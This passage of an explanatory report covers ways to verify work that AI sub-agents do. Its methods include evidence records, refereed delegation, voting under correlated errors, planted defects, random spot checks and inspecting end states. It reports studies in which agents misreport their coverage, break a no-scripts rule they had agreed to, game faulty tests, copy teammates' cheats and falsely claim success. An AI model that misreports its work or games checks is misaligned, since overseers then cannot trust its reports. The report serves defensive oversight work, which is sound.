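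Other systems already use parts of this method. In *FinVerify* (2026), which checks the work of financial agents, the record must include an exact quotation for each number. A program checks that the quotation is in the source and contains the number, and discards the quotation if either check fails. If required evidence is missing, the verifier abstains instead of accepting the answer. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) rejects any claim that lacks a pointer to its evidence, before anyone examines the claim.

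Exact comparison will reject some honest entries. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) presents a checker for explanations of credit card recommendations. The model has to list the evidence, names and numbers behind each claim. In a small study, the checker rejected four claims that three human raters accepted, mostly because the model wrote 2400.0 where the data had 2400.00. For quoted code, the program should at least ignore spaces at the end of a line.

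Ferguson and colleagues found that models also often failed to produce valid records when the output was long. Only 39% of records were valid for research papers with more than 100 citations to list, and no model produced a valid record for a schema with 369 fields. A form covering 40 files, with five values for each, has 200 values. The delegator can avoid such a long record by having the sub-agent submit a short form after each file and using a program to combine them.

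When a check fails, many systems send the error message back to the model and ask it to try again. If the program treated "not opened" as an error, the retry would push the sub-agent towards inventing an entry. Retrying after a wrong quotation has a similar problem, because the sub-agent can quickly look up the correct line without reviewing the file. It is safer to accept "not opened" as a valid answer and to put every file with a failed entry back on the list for review.

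### A form that a script can fill in

A short script can complete all 40 entries. It computes each file's hash, copies a distinctive line from the middle, and writes "reviewed" next to it. Every check passes, even if none of the code entered the model's context.

Agents have taken similar shortcuts. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told six now-outdated models to open each file individually and not to use scripts or other agents. None complied in any of 60 sessions under ordinary conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the instruction in all ten of its sessions and then ignored it each time. In the paper's example, it handled 50 files in a single call.

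When Shin removed the tools that made this possible, compliance rose to about 75%. A delegator that controls the runtime can do the same by giving the sub-agent a tool that opens one file at a time and no way to run scripts. The review will take longer, and a sub-agent that must also run the test suite needs a way to run commands.

A genuine quotation covers only one line of a file. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, many agents that had accessed every file had read less than half of the text, yet could have supplied a genuine quotation from each file. To find out how much of a file the sub-agent received, the delegator has to compare the entries with receipts or the transcript.

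The form also doesn't cover what the sub-agent writes outside it. Gupta's checker examines only the evidence, names and numbers that the model lists, so an unsupported figure in the model's explanation goes unchecked if the model leaves it off the list. Similarly, a sub-agent can submit 40 accurate entries and add an unchecked claim that the payments module is "safe to release". The delegator's software should base its decision on the form's fields alone.

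A sub-agent can support a claim that a file has a defect more easily than a claim that it has none. For a defect, the schema can require a file, a line, a quotation and a test that fails because of the defect, and a program can check all four. For a file with no reported defects, the sub-agent has no comparable evidence to submit. It could describe what each function does, but a program can't compare a description with the code, and a model can often guess the description from the function's name.

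Evidence that the sub-agent read a file is still useful. Agents in OverclaimBench reported a planted defect in 83.2% of cases when all the lines needed to recognise it had entered their context, and in 1.8% when they had not. In the other 16.8% of the first group, the agent had read the necessary lines but did not report the defect. Its entry for that file could still have had the right hash, a genuine quotation and the status "reviewed".

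## Giving the same task to several agents

A sub-agent can read file 17, miss the defect, and still return valid receipts and a report that matches the schema. A second agent given the same file might notice the defect. The delegator can compare the two reports without reading any code, and if they differ, it knows where to look. If they agree, what it can conclude depends on why two agents might give the same answer.

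### Two servers and a referee

Duplication works best for ordinary programs, where a given input has only one correct output. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) described *refereed delegation*, in which a weak client sends the same program to several powerful servers and is sure to get the right answer if at least one of them is honest.

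If the servers return the same output, the client accepts it. If the outputs differ, a *referee*, which can be the client itself, looks for the first step where the two runs differ to work out which server is wrong. The referee doesn't rerun the whole program, because a client with enough computing power to do that would have little need for the servers.

Suppose the program has 1,000 steps, and each server can supply a hash of its complete state after any of them. Both servers start from the same state and end in different ones. The referee asks for the hashes at the halfway point, then keeps halving the stretch that contains the disagreement:

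```
after step   server A   server B
0            7c...      7c...      same
1,000        e1...      4b...      different
500          a9...      a9...      same, so look later
750          03...      d8...      different, so look earlier
...
617          5f...      5f...      same
618          b2...      91...      different
```

Ten questions are enough for 1,000 steps, and twenty for a million. The referee then obtains the state after step 617, which both servers agreed on, and runs only step 618. The hash of its result can match at most one of the servers' two hashes, and the referee rejects any server whose hash doesn't match.

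One honest server is enough because all of its hashes are correct. Whatever a dishonest server claims, the search ends at a step where both servers agree on the starting state, so that state is correct. When the referee runs the step itself, its result must match the honest server's. A majority vote among ten servers fails if six of them collude, but a referee that settles disputes pair by pair will accept one honest server's output even if the other nine are dishonest. If all the servers are dishonest and return the same wrong output, there is no dispute, and the client accepts it.

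### Verde and the price of exact arithmetic

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to training and running neural networks. The program's state can be many gigabytes. Hashing it once takes about 15 seconds for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so it is impractical for the providers to do this after every training step.

In Verde, the two providers save a limited number of checkpoints, such as 20. If their results differ, the referee finds the first checkpoint that doesn't match, and both providers rerun only the training between it and the previous checkpoint, saving 20 new checkpoints along the way. They repeat this until they have narrowed the disagreement to a single training step. With 20 checkpoints each time, a provider reruns less than 6% of the original work and stores a few hundred gigabytes for the 8-billion-parameter model. With 100, it reruns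 about 1.1% but stores a few terabytes.

The referee then narrows the dispute to one operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. If the providers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the model's specification. If they disagree about a weight, a Merkle proof shows which of them changed it. The referee runs the operation only if the providers claim different outputs from the same inputs. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

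All of this requires honest providers to get exactly the same result. Unlike Token-DiFR, a hash comparison can't allow for the small rounding differences between GPUs, so the referee could reject an honest provider because of its hardware. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a software library that makes every GPU do additions in the same order. It still calculates different entries of a matrix in parallel, but adds up the terms of each entry one after another.

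The table shows how much longer the models took with RepOps than with standard software:

| Model | GPU | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

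Two providers that both run the largest model this way use about four times the computing time of one ordinary run. Arun and colleagues compared this with cryptographic proofs, which then took at least 10,000 times as much computing as the original computation. FlashProve has since brought that figure below 100 times. Refereed delegation still takes much less computing, but a proof doesn't depend on any provider being honest.

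RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per provider, while commercial services commonly use lower precision and spread large models over many GPUs. The guarantee also fails if the providers share a fault, which could happen if they rent machines in the same data centre. Blockchains such as Arbitrum and Optimism use dispute systems based on refereed delegation.

In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) extend the idea to deciding which of two models makes better predictions when checking a prediction takes an expensive laboratory experiment. No one can settle this question by rerunning a program. In the simplest version, two competing parties report the experimental values. If they disagree about any of them, the client runs one disputed experiment and then relies on the party that was right about it.

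The payments company could try this with two code reviewers. If one reports a defect on line 212 of file 17 and the other reports none, the company reads line 212. But it shouldn't then accept the rest of the report from whichever reviewer was right. The rule of accepting the winner's answer depends on one party being right about everything, and an honest reviewer can be right about line 212 and wrong about the next file.

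### When two honest reports differ

Agents doing open-ended work seldom produce identical results. One reviewer may report a missing check in file 9 and another a rounding error in file 30, and both may be correct, so a difference between their reports doesn't show that either misbehaved. A referee also has no single step to repeat, because once the agents open different files, they have different information and make different choices.

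The company could force the runs to match by specifying the same open-weight model, random seed, tool results and order of arithmetic, so that the second provider would reproduce the first one's report exactly. If the model opened 31 files and wrote "all 40 files reviewed", both providers would return that sentence, and the referee would have nothing to resolve. Exact duplication can catch a provider that tampers with the computation, but the company needs agents that make different mistakes to catch the model's own errors.

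### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three agents each answer the question "does file 17 contain a defect?" and each is wrong 10% of the time. The company goes with the majority, which is wrong if at least two agents are wrong:

```
exactly two wrong    3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027
all three wrong      0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1     = 0.001
majority wrong                             0.028, or 2.8%
```

This calculation assumes that the agents err independently. A *shared error* is a mistake that several agents make because they have the same training, source or premise. Suppose that each of the three agents is still wrong in 10% of cases, but all three share half of those errors. They are then all wrong together in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, each agent errs independently about 5.3% of the time. The majority is now wrong in 5.8% of all cases.

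| Number of agents | Majority wrong if all errors are independent | Majority wrong if half are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

More agents soon eliminate the independent errors, but no number of them can bring the total below the shared 5%.

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, rely on agents making errors independently. Their system breaks work into small actions, gives each one to five cheap models and takes the most common answer. If the vote is close, it adds as many as eight more agents. They calculate that if each agent errs 5% of the time, a vote of five errs in about 0.11% of cases and a vote of thirteen can meet the manufacturing standard of 3.4 errors per million. They also report exactly 3.4 errors per million for three business applications.

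Patel and colleagues measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always occur together. For models from different families the figure was 0.08, which sounds negligible. But they also give a formula for correlated errors, and with their own numbers it produces:

```
0.92 × 0.000001 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004
```

That is 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the rate Patel and colleagues report. They nevertheless write that eleven agents could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, because they made a mistake in rearranging the formula. Rearranged correctly, the formula gives a limit of about 0.00005 even for thirteen agents. They do acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that every agent makes.

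### Different models, similar mistakes

Using models from several AI companies does less to make errors independent than one would expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

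Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A delegator that upgrades all its agents will therefore get fewer errors, but the agents are more likely to share those that remain. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

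Models sold under different brand names can behave almost identically. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. In Bruckner's later one-word test, a newer Palmyra model was almost indistinguishable from a Qwen model. A delegator that pays two vendors for variety may therefore not be getting it.

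Some of the agreement could occur because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusted for this by estimating from other models how tempting each wrong answer was. Pairs of models still shared more failures than chance would predict.

They also looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. It helped to measure how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' texts together, which shows how many patterns of wording the texts share. Comparing the meaning of the models' answers to open-ended questions didn't help. Shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar wording and 0.086 for the least similar, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Choosing models with less similar wording could cut shared failures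 beyond chance by about half, at least on exam-style questions.

Asking one model repeatedly is cheaper, but it mostly measures how consistent the model is. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times, collecting 265,000 answers. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of the full-size model's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often but was slightly more accurate. Current models do far better on these questions, so the 48% is out of date. The more lasting result is that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

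### When all ten runs are wrong

A sub-agent usually returns a report or a spreadsheet with many separate claims, which is harder to compare than an answer to an exam question. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 produce this kind of work ten times for each of several hundred tasks in banking, law and consulting, then compared the results claim by claim.

All ten runs agreed on 917 claims, but 34% of the agreed values were wrong. The runs disagreed on another 775 claims. At least one run had the right answer for 74% of these, but the most common answer was right for only 47%. Choosing the most common answer would therefore have discarded a correct answer for about 27% of the disputed claims.

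VeriHarness uses the same model to check the ten runs against the source files, without access to the correct answers. In one session, a *resolver* looks for evidence to settle disagreements between the runs. In another, a *challenger* tries to disprove what all the runs agree on and looks for requirements they all missed. A third session uses both sets of findings to choose the best run and correct it. In an illustrative case, two runs take a revenue of 100 million from a draft report and a third takes 120 million from the final version. The resolver finds that the final version replaced the draft. The challenger finds that the source gives the currency as euros, an error that voting could not have corrected because all three runs said dollars.

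Across five sets of office, spreadsheet and programming tasks, the average scores were:

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote over ten runs | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Run chosen by VeriHarness | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Chosen run after corrections | 53.4 | 56.1 |

Voting took ten times the work and improved the results by less than one point. Opening the source files improved them by several more points, though even the corrected results are far from reliable.

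On the banking, law and consulting tasks, the challenger never rejected a claim that all ten runs had right, but it upheld some that all ten had wrong. In about 70% of those cases, it checked an intermediate result, found it correct and stopped, but the error was in a later step. For example, it might recalculate two years' revenue correctly but miss that the growth rate compares the wrong years.

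Zhang and colleagues also let the model write new checking instructions based on its past failures. In separate experiments on two sets of tasks, it came up with the same rule both times, that a recalculation matching the other runs does not count as confirmation. This is sensible because a checker that starts from the same misreading will get the same number.

For Claude Opus 4.8, choosing a run cost $3.92 per task, and both choosing and correcting it cost about three times as much. The ten runs themselves cost more, at around $40, based on an average of about $4 per run (the study's roughly 26,000 runs cost over $100,000).

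### Which votes deserve a check

Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated when a delegator that can check only some answers would be wrong to start with the closest votes. In their model, nine agents vote on a yes-or-no question, and each normally errs 20% of the time. In 10% of cases, they all rely on the same bad source and err much more often. A verifier that errs 2% of the time can replace the majority's answer, but it can examine only about a quarter of the cases.

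| Agents' error rate with the bad source | No checks | Random checks | Closest votes checked | Most useful checks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.57% wrong | 9.06% | 7.93% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 11.75% wrong | 9.41% | 9.98% | 6.73% |

In the second row, checking close votes is worse than checking at random, and the most useful votes to check are the unanimous ones. Out of 1,000 cases, 900 have a sound source, and all nine agents are right in about 121 of those. In the other 100 cases, all nine are wrong in about 39. So about 39 of the roughly 160 unanimous votes are wrong, or 24%.

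These rates are invented, and a real delegator won't know its own in advance. Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest estimating the real rates by checking a sample of votes at every margin, including unanimous ones. Unless a delegator checks some unanimous answers, it won't find out how often they are wrong.

A correction may also fail to last if the agents keep copying one another. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (Shivam Gupta, 2026) models 16 copies of a record, 14 of them wrong. In an ordinary update, an agent reads three random copies and writes the majority value into another. In a verification, someone consults the original source and sets one random copy to the correct value. Nine verifications should on average bring the wrong copies just below half, but the group then recovers only 52% of the time. Recovering 95% of the time takes 23 verifications. Some verifications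 land on a copy that is already correct, and later copying can restore the wrong majority.

The remedy is much simpler if the delegator can write to every copy, because it can then read the source once and correct all 16. Gupta also tested different verification schedules with two small GPT-4.1 models and found no clear advantage for any schedule. But in the preliminary tests, when two of three reports were wrong and GPT-4.1 mini had no other evidence, it followed the majority and wrote the wrong value in 95 of 96 cases. Three reviewers that disagree about file 17 should therefore reread the file instead of each other's conclusions.

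### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that can see each other's work may also learn to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study this. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

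Seven percent of the GPT-5.6-luna agents that worked alone cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of these, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated when it contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

Catching the cheat didn't fully stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record cheated too, although the one they saw was nearly always marked as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

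Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a method, and there is evidence for each. Telling agents that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, without showing them a cheat, raised the number that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. Some agents also copied a rejected cheat, which gave them code that passed the test but no sign of approval.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. When one agent cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents followed its example. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to two after a second warning. Once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Models also differed in how often they cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

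All the experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so the rates may not apply to skipped files. The results are still a good reason to keep reviewers apart. If five agents share a notebook, the others can copy the first one's shortcut, and five matching reports may then be little better evidence than one. The delegator can give each agent its own context and withhold the other reports until all the agents have submitted theirs.

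Starting a new agent for each task also reduces cheating. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

### Three reviews of the same 40 files

Suppose the payments company has three agents review the 40 files, using different models and separate contexts. Two report that line 212 of file 17 divides by zero when a rate is missing, and the third reports no defect there. The third agent may have skipped the file, misread it or obeyed an instruction planted in a comment. The company can check for the defect by reading line 212, without finding out why the third report differs.

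Duplication is most useful in cases like this, when only one agent is careless or hijacked. It works less well if the planted instruction is in the file, since all three agents will read it and may all obey it. The company also pays for three reviews instead of one.

Agreement on a specific defect is good evidence that both agents read the code, as long as neither saw the other's report. Two agents are very unlikely to invent the same fault on the same line. Agreement that a file has no defects is much weaker evidence, because an agent can guess that without opening the file. If 38 of the 40 files are sound, three agents that mark every file as sound without opening any will agree on all 40 and be right about 38.

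The claim "all 40 files reviewed" is no more credible when several agents repeat it. Each agent is describing its own work, so one agent's claim is no evidence that another read anything. In OverclaimBench, most of the reports that admitted no gap came from agents that had left files unopened. The company should therefore usually expect three reports that mention no unread files, even if none of the agents finished the job.

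## Planted defects, spot checks and inspection of the end state

If three reports mark file 17 as sound, the payments company still can't tell whether any sub-agent read it. It could learn more by planting a defect in one of the 40 files before the review and then looking for that defect in each report. This is a *known-answer check*, a part of the task whose correct result the delegator knows and the sub-agent does not. It takes far less work than having several agents do the whole review.

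### Planted results in distributed computing

Known-answer checks for delegated computing go back to around 2001, when projects were splitting huge computations among strangers' home computers. A project might give each participant a range of encryption keys and ask whether any key decrypts a given message. Nearly every range contains no such key, so a participant who did nothing could answer "not found" and almost always be right.

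*Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) proposes hiding extra targets in the task. The supervisor secretly picks a few keys from the participant's range, computes each key's output, and adds those outputs to the list of targets. The participant can't tell them from the real target and has to return the key for each. With four planted targets, a participant who searches only half the range will find all four about one time in 16. The supervisor also has to hide how many targets it planted, or the participant could stop after finding the last one.

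Sarmenta's MIT thesis, *Volunteer Computing* (2001), analysed a related method called *spot-checking*, which also appeared in *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems* (2001). At random times, the project gives a worker a task whose correct result is already known. If the worker gets the task wrong, the project discards everything that worker has submitted and, if possible, bars the worker from returning.

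If one piece of work in ten is a spot check, the project has to hand out only 11% more work. A worker that always cheats has about a 0.5% chance of completing 50 pieces without being caught. A cleverer cheat falsifies only about one piece in five. Even if a fifth of all workers do this, fewer than 2% of the accepted results are wrong on average. If a fifth of the answers are wrong, voting by repeating each piece until six answers match takes at least six times the work and still leaves just over 1% of results wrong.

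In *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, Sarmenta combined spot checks with voting, repeating each piece of work only until the workers who returned its result had passed enough checks or enough of them agreed. In simulations, the combined method took about three times the original work to reach an error rate of one in a million, compared with an estimated 32 times for voting alone. These figures assume that dishonest workers choose independently which results to falsify, but agents running the same model may well skip the same files.

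Sarmenta also warned that spot checks fail when nearly every correct answer is "not found". A worker that always gives that answer passes every check except those with something to find. Work suitable for those checks is rare, and if a project reuses it, cheats can learn to recognise it. A file review has the same problem, because most files have no serious defect. The company can solve it by planting new defects, much as Golle and Mironov planted new targets.

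### The defects in OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* planted 15 defects, one to four per scenario. In the payments service, for example, a function that posts a batch of transactions checks the user's permission for the first account only. In the cloud settings, the response to a fraud alarm is switched off. In the planning documents, a nightly backup reports success although its remote stage has not worked for weeks.

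Before running any agents, the researchers registered each defect with a short description and a list of every file and line needed to recognise it. They then checked each entry in three ways:

1. A model that received only the relevant files had to report the defect.
2. It had to stop reporting the defect once the researchers had repaired it.
3. If the evidence was spread over several files, it had to report nothing when any of them was missing.

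The third check supports the benchmark's strict definition of reading, under which an agent has read a defect only if every registered line appeared in the results of its tool calls. A language model then judged whether the agent's report identified the underlying problem, regardless of its wording.

Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read and 1.8% of the others. The share that they missed also depended on what they had opened and how they described it:

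| Coverage and report | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left files unopened and claimed full coverage | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

The paper's discussion describes the first two rows as differing in the risk that a run misses at least one defect, but the figures are based on individual defects. Agents that admitted a gap in their work missed the most, partly because many of these runs came from the proof review, where defects were hard to find, but their users at least knew the review was incomplete.

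In the separate experiment on delegation, agents reported 49.9% of the defects when they worked alone and 69.6% when they had to use sub-agents. The extra reading therefore improved the reviews as well as the coverage figures.

### What a found or missed defect implies

Suppose the company thinks it equally likely that the sub-agent did or did not read the lines with the planted defect. With the benchmark's rates, it can update that estimate once it sees the report:

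```
                     lines read    lines not read
defect reported        83.2%            1.8%
defect missed          16.8%           98.2%

if reported:   0.832 / (0.832 + 0.018) = 0.98
if missed:     0.168 / (0.168 + 0.982) = 0.15
```

If the initial probability that the sub-agent read the lines containing a planted defect is 50%, it rises to about 98% when the sub-agent reports the defect and falls to about 15% when it doesn't. Starting at 50% is reasonable because the benchmark's totals imply that agents read the evidence about 59% of the time.

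The starting estimate matters much more when the sub-agent misses the defect. If the company was 90% sure that the sub-agent reads everything, a miss lowers that probability only to about 61%. The company should check the transcript or plant another defect before it accuses anyone.

The result applies only to the lines that contain the defect. A sub-agent that finds a defect in file 17 may have skipped file 18, or the rest of file 17. A sub-agent that misses a defect may still have read part of the evidence, because the benchmark counts a defect as unread if even one registered line is missing.

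The rates are averages over very different tasks and models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61% of the defects when one company served it and 42% when another did. A delegator that wants reliable probabilities has to measure the rates for its own agents and kind of defect.

### Choosing a defect to plant

A missed defect is weaker evidence that a sub-agent skipped the work when the defect is harder to find. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight review agents on 265 code changes with known security holes, and the agents found between 32.5% and 78.1% of them. If a sub-agent that read the material would report a planted defect only 32.5% of the time, a miss would lower the probability that it had read the material from 50% to about 40%, so the company would learn very little from the miss.

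A planted defect can also be too easy to find. A password written into the code is a poor test of reading because a keyword search will find it. OverclaimBench avoids defects that a single keyword search would reveal. Agents are also fairly good at guessing where errors are. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written drafts against company filings. When it could make only one lookup, it chose the line with the planted error 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. Finding a planted defect is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that an agent checked all the material evenly.

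A planted defect has to look like a mistake the code's programmers could have made. The sub-agent may recognize it from an odd coding style or, if it can see the project's version history, from a one-line change made an hour before the review. The company should plant defects in a copy without that history, replace them regularly, and make sure none reaches the released code.

The report also has to identify the right problem. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test with 65 planted defects and 69 control changes without defects. Without the controls, a reviewer that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The pipeline's checks stopped 64 of the 65 defects. Its reviewing agent rejected 46 of them, and in 44 cases it gave the planted defect as the reason. But the models tested as reviewers also rejected between 0 and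 40 of the controls, and those that caught the most defects raised the most false alarms, although most of the objections to the controls did identify real weaknesses.

### Ten questions about forty files

Planting good defects takes effort, and the company may not want to alter its code at all. It can instead pick some files at random and check what the sub-agent wrote about them. Suppose the sub-agent skipped 8 of the 40 files and the company checks ten. The chance that all ten come from the 32 files the sub-agent did open is:

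```
32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38 × ... × 23/31 = 0.076
```

The sample therefore includes at least one skipped file about 92% of the time. Other cases work in the same way:

| Files skipped | 5 files checked | 10 files checked | 20 files checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 40 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 of 40 | 43% | 70% | 95% |
| 8 of 40 | 69% | 92% | 99.8% |

Random checks often reveal widespread skipping but usually miss one or two skipped files, as *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) points out. For a given share of skipped files, the total number of files hardly affects the chance of detection. If a sub-agent skipped a fifth of 10,000 files, ten random checks would still have an 89% chance of finding at least one of them.

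The sub-agent should hand in notes on all 40 files before the company draws the sample of ten, and it has to be unable to predict the draw. If it knew which ten files would be checked, it could open only those and describe them correctly, and the company would learn nothing about the other 30.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) uses this order to audit companies that train models for clients. The company first uses a hash to commit to a record of every training step, and the auditor then draws the steps to rerun. Since the company can no longer change which records are bad, the sampling formula gives the exact chance of selecting a bad one. The payments company doesn't need the hashes, because notes on 40 files are short enough for the sub-agent to send in full.

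The notes have to contain something that a person would not know without reading the code. For each file, the company could ask when the code refuses a payment, or what it does when a value is missing. Someone then opens the ten files and compares the notes with the code. This can take up to a quarter of the work of the review, though a narrow question makes it faster.

Even then, a sub-agent can sometimes guess correctly from a file's name. If each check exposes a skipped file only half the time, the company's chance of catching the sub-agent falls from 92% to 67%. Running more checks can make up for this. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing language model providers, gives an extreme example in which a tenth of the replies are dishonest and a check exposes a dishonest reply only 1% of the time. About 3,000 checks would still catch the provider 95% of the time.

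Honest sub-agents will fail some checks too. If one answers incorrectly on 5% of the files it has read, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten checks. After a single failure, it is therefore better to check ten more files than to refuse payment.

A company that has the full transcript can count how many of the 40 files the sub-agent opened, without sampling. Comparing the sub-agent's notes with the code is still useful because it shows whether the sub-agent understood the files.

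### Inspecting the result itself

Many tasks leave a result that the delegator can inspect without knowing how the sub-agent produced it. If a sub-agent reports that it issued a refund, the delegator can look for the refund in the database. If it reports that the tests pass, the delegator can run them. If it cites a web page, the delegator can fetch the page and look for the claim, although finding it there doesn't prove that the sub-agent read the page.

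Inspecting the end state avoids a weakness of reading the transcript. Advani found that some agents looked up data and changed nothing, then claimed to have finished. Language-model judges tended to treat a long series of actions as a sign of success, but querying the database would show that nothing had changed. Easier tasks had higher rates of false success because agents claimed completion after little exploration. A delegator that inspects only the results of difficult tasks could therefore miss many false claims.

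*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) notes that a transcript may omit the final state, so a verifier that reads only the transcript has to rely on what the agent chose to record. In the paper's system, language models break the result into claims and propose a check for each, such as running a test or opening a file. An ordinary program computes the verdict from the evidence.

*DeployBench* (2026) applies a strict version of this to agents that install the software from research papers. After the agent stops, a program searches the logs for crashes and missing components, then reruns the paper's experiment and looks for output that the software could not produce just by starting up. The agent never sees this program, which makes it hard to set up a machine that only appears to work.

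A test suite is useful only if it fails when the code is wrong. The developer in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." To check a test, the project recreated the failure that the test was supposed to detect and confirmed that the test then failed. The payments company can do the same by planting a defect in a copy of the code and running the suite on it. If the suite still passes, a passing result is weak evidence that the code works, no matter who ran the tests.

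### Actions that took effect despite an error

A sub-agent can also report a failure honestly and be wrong. Suppose it asks a server to send a customer a welcome message. The server sends the message, but its reply gets lost and the sub-agent sees a timeout. The tool call's log will show an error, even though the customer has the message. If the sub-agent retries, the customer gets a second one.

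Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana tested a remedy for this in a simulation, reported in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026). One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The other was to enter an invoice and mark it as recorded. The simulated tools sometimes timed out after doing the work, showed old data for a while, completed only part of an action, or ran into a conflicting change. At the highest fault level, the probability of a timeout was 35%.

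In the baseline, the agent retried immediately after an error. In the other version, software around the tool first checked whether the intended change had already happened, and retried only if it had not. It also gave each request an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets a server recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. Both versions used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite and allowed one retry. Each row of the table compares 25 runs of each version:

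| Task | Faults | Succeeded, immediate retry | Succeeded, check first | Duplicates, immediate retry | Duplicates, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

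The paper calls the reduction in duplicates significant in all six settings, but by its own figures only four reach the usual threshold. The comparison also favours the remedy, because the baseline instructed the agent to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. The experiment therefore shows what blind retries can do, but it doesn't measure how often agents would make them if left to decide.

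In a separate run on the customer task, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tried checking without retrying. This succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for checking and then retrying and 58% for immediate retries. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking the end state.

The table also shows how an inspection can miss part of the task. When the check was used under high faults, every customer run counted as a success, yet 20% of them repeated some action. The success condition in the paper covers the customer's status and activation time but not the number of messages, so a run that sent two could still pass. The delegator has to list everything that should be true afterwards, including which actions should have happened only once.

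A database may show old data for a few seconds after a change, so the software in the experiment allowed "unknown" as a result and checked again later. A delegator should do the same before it gives a failed job to another sub-agent, since that is also a retry.

### Work that leaves no end state

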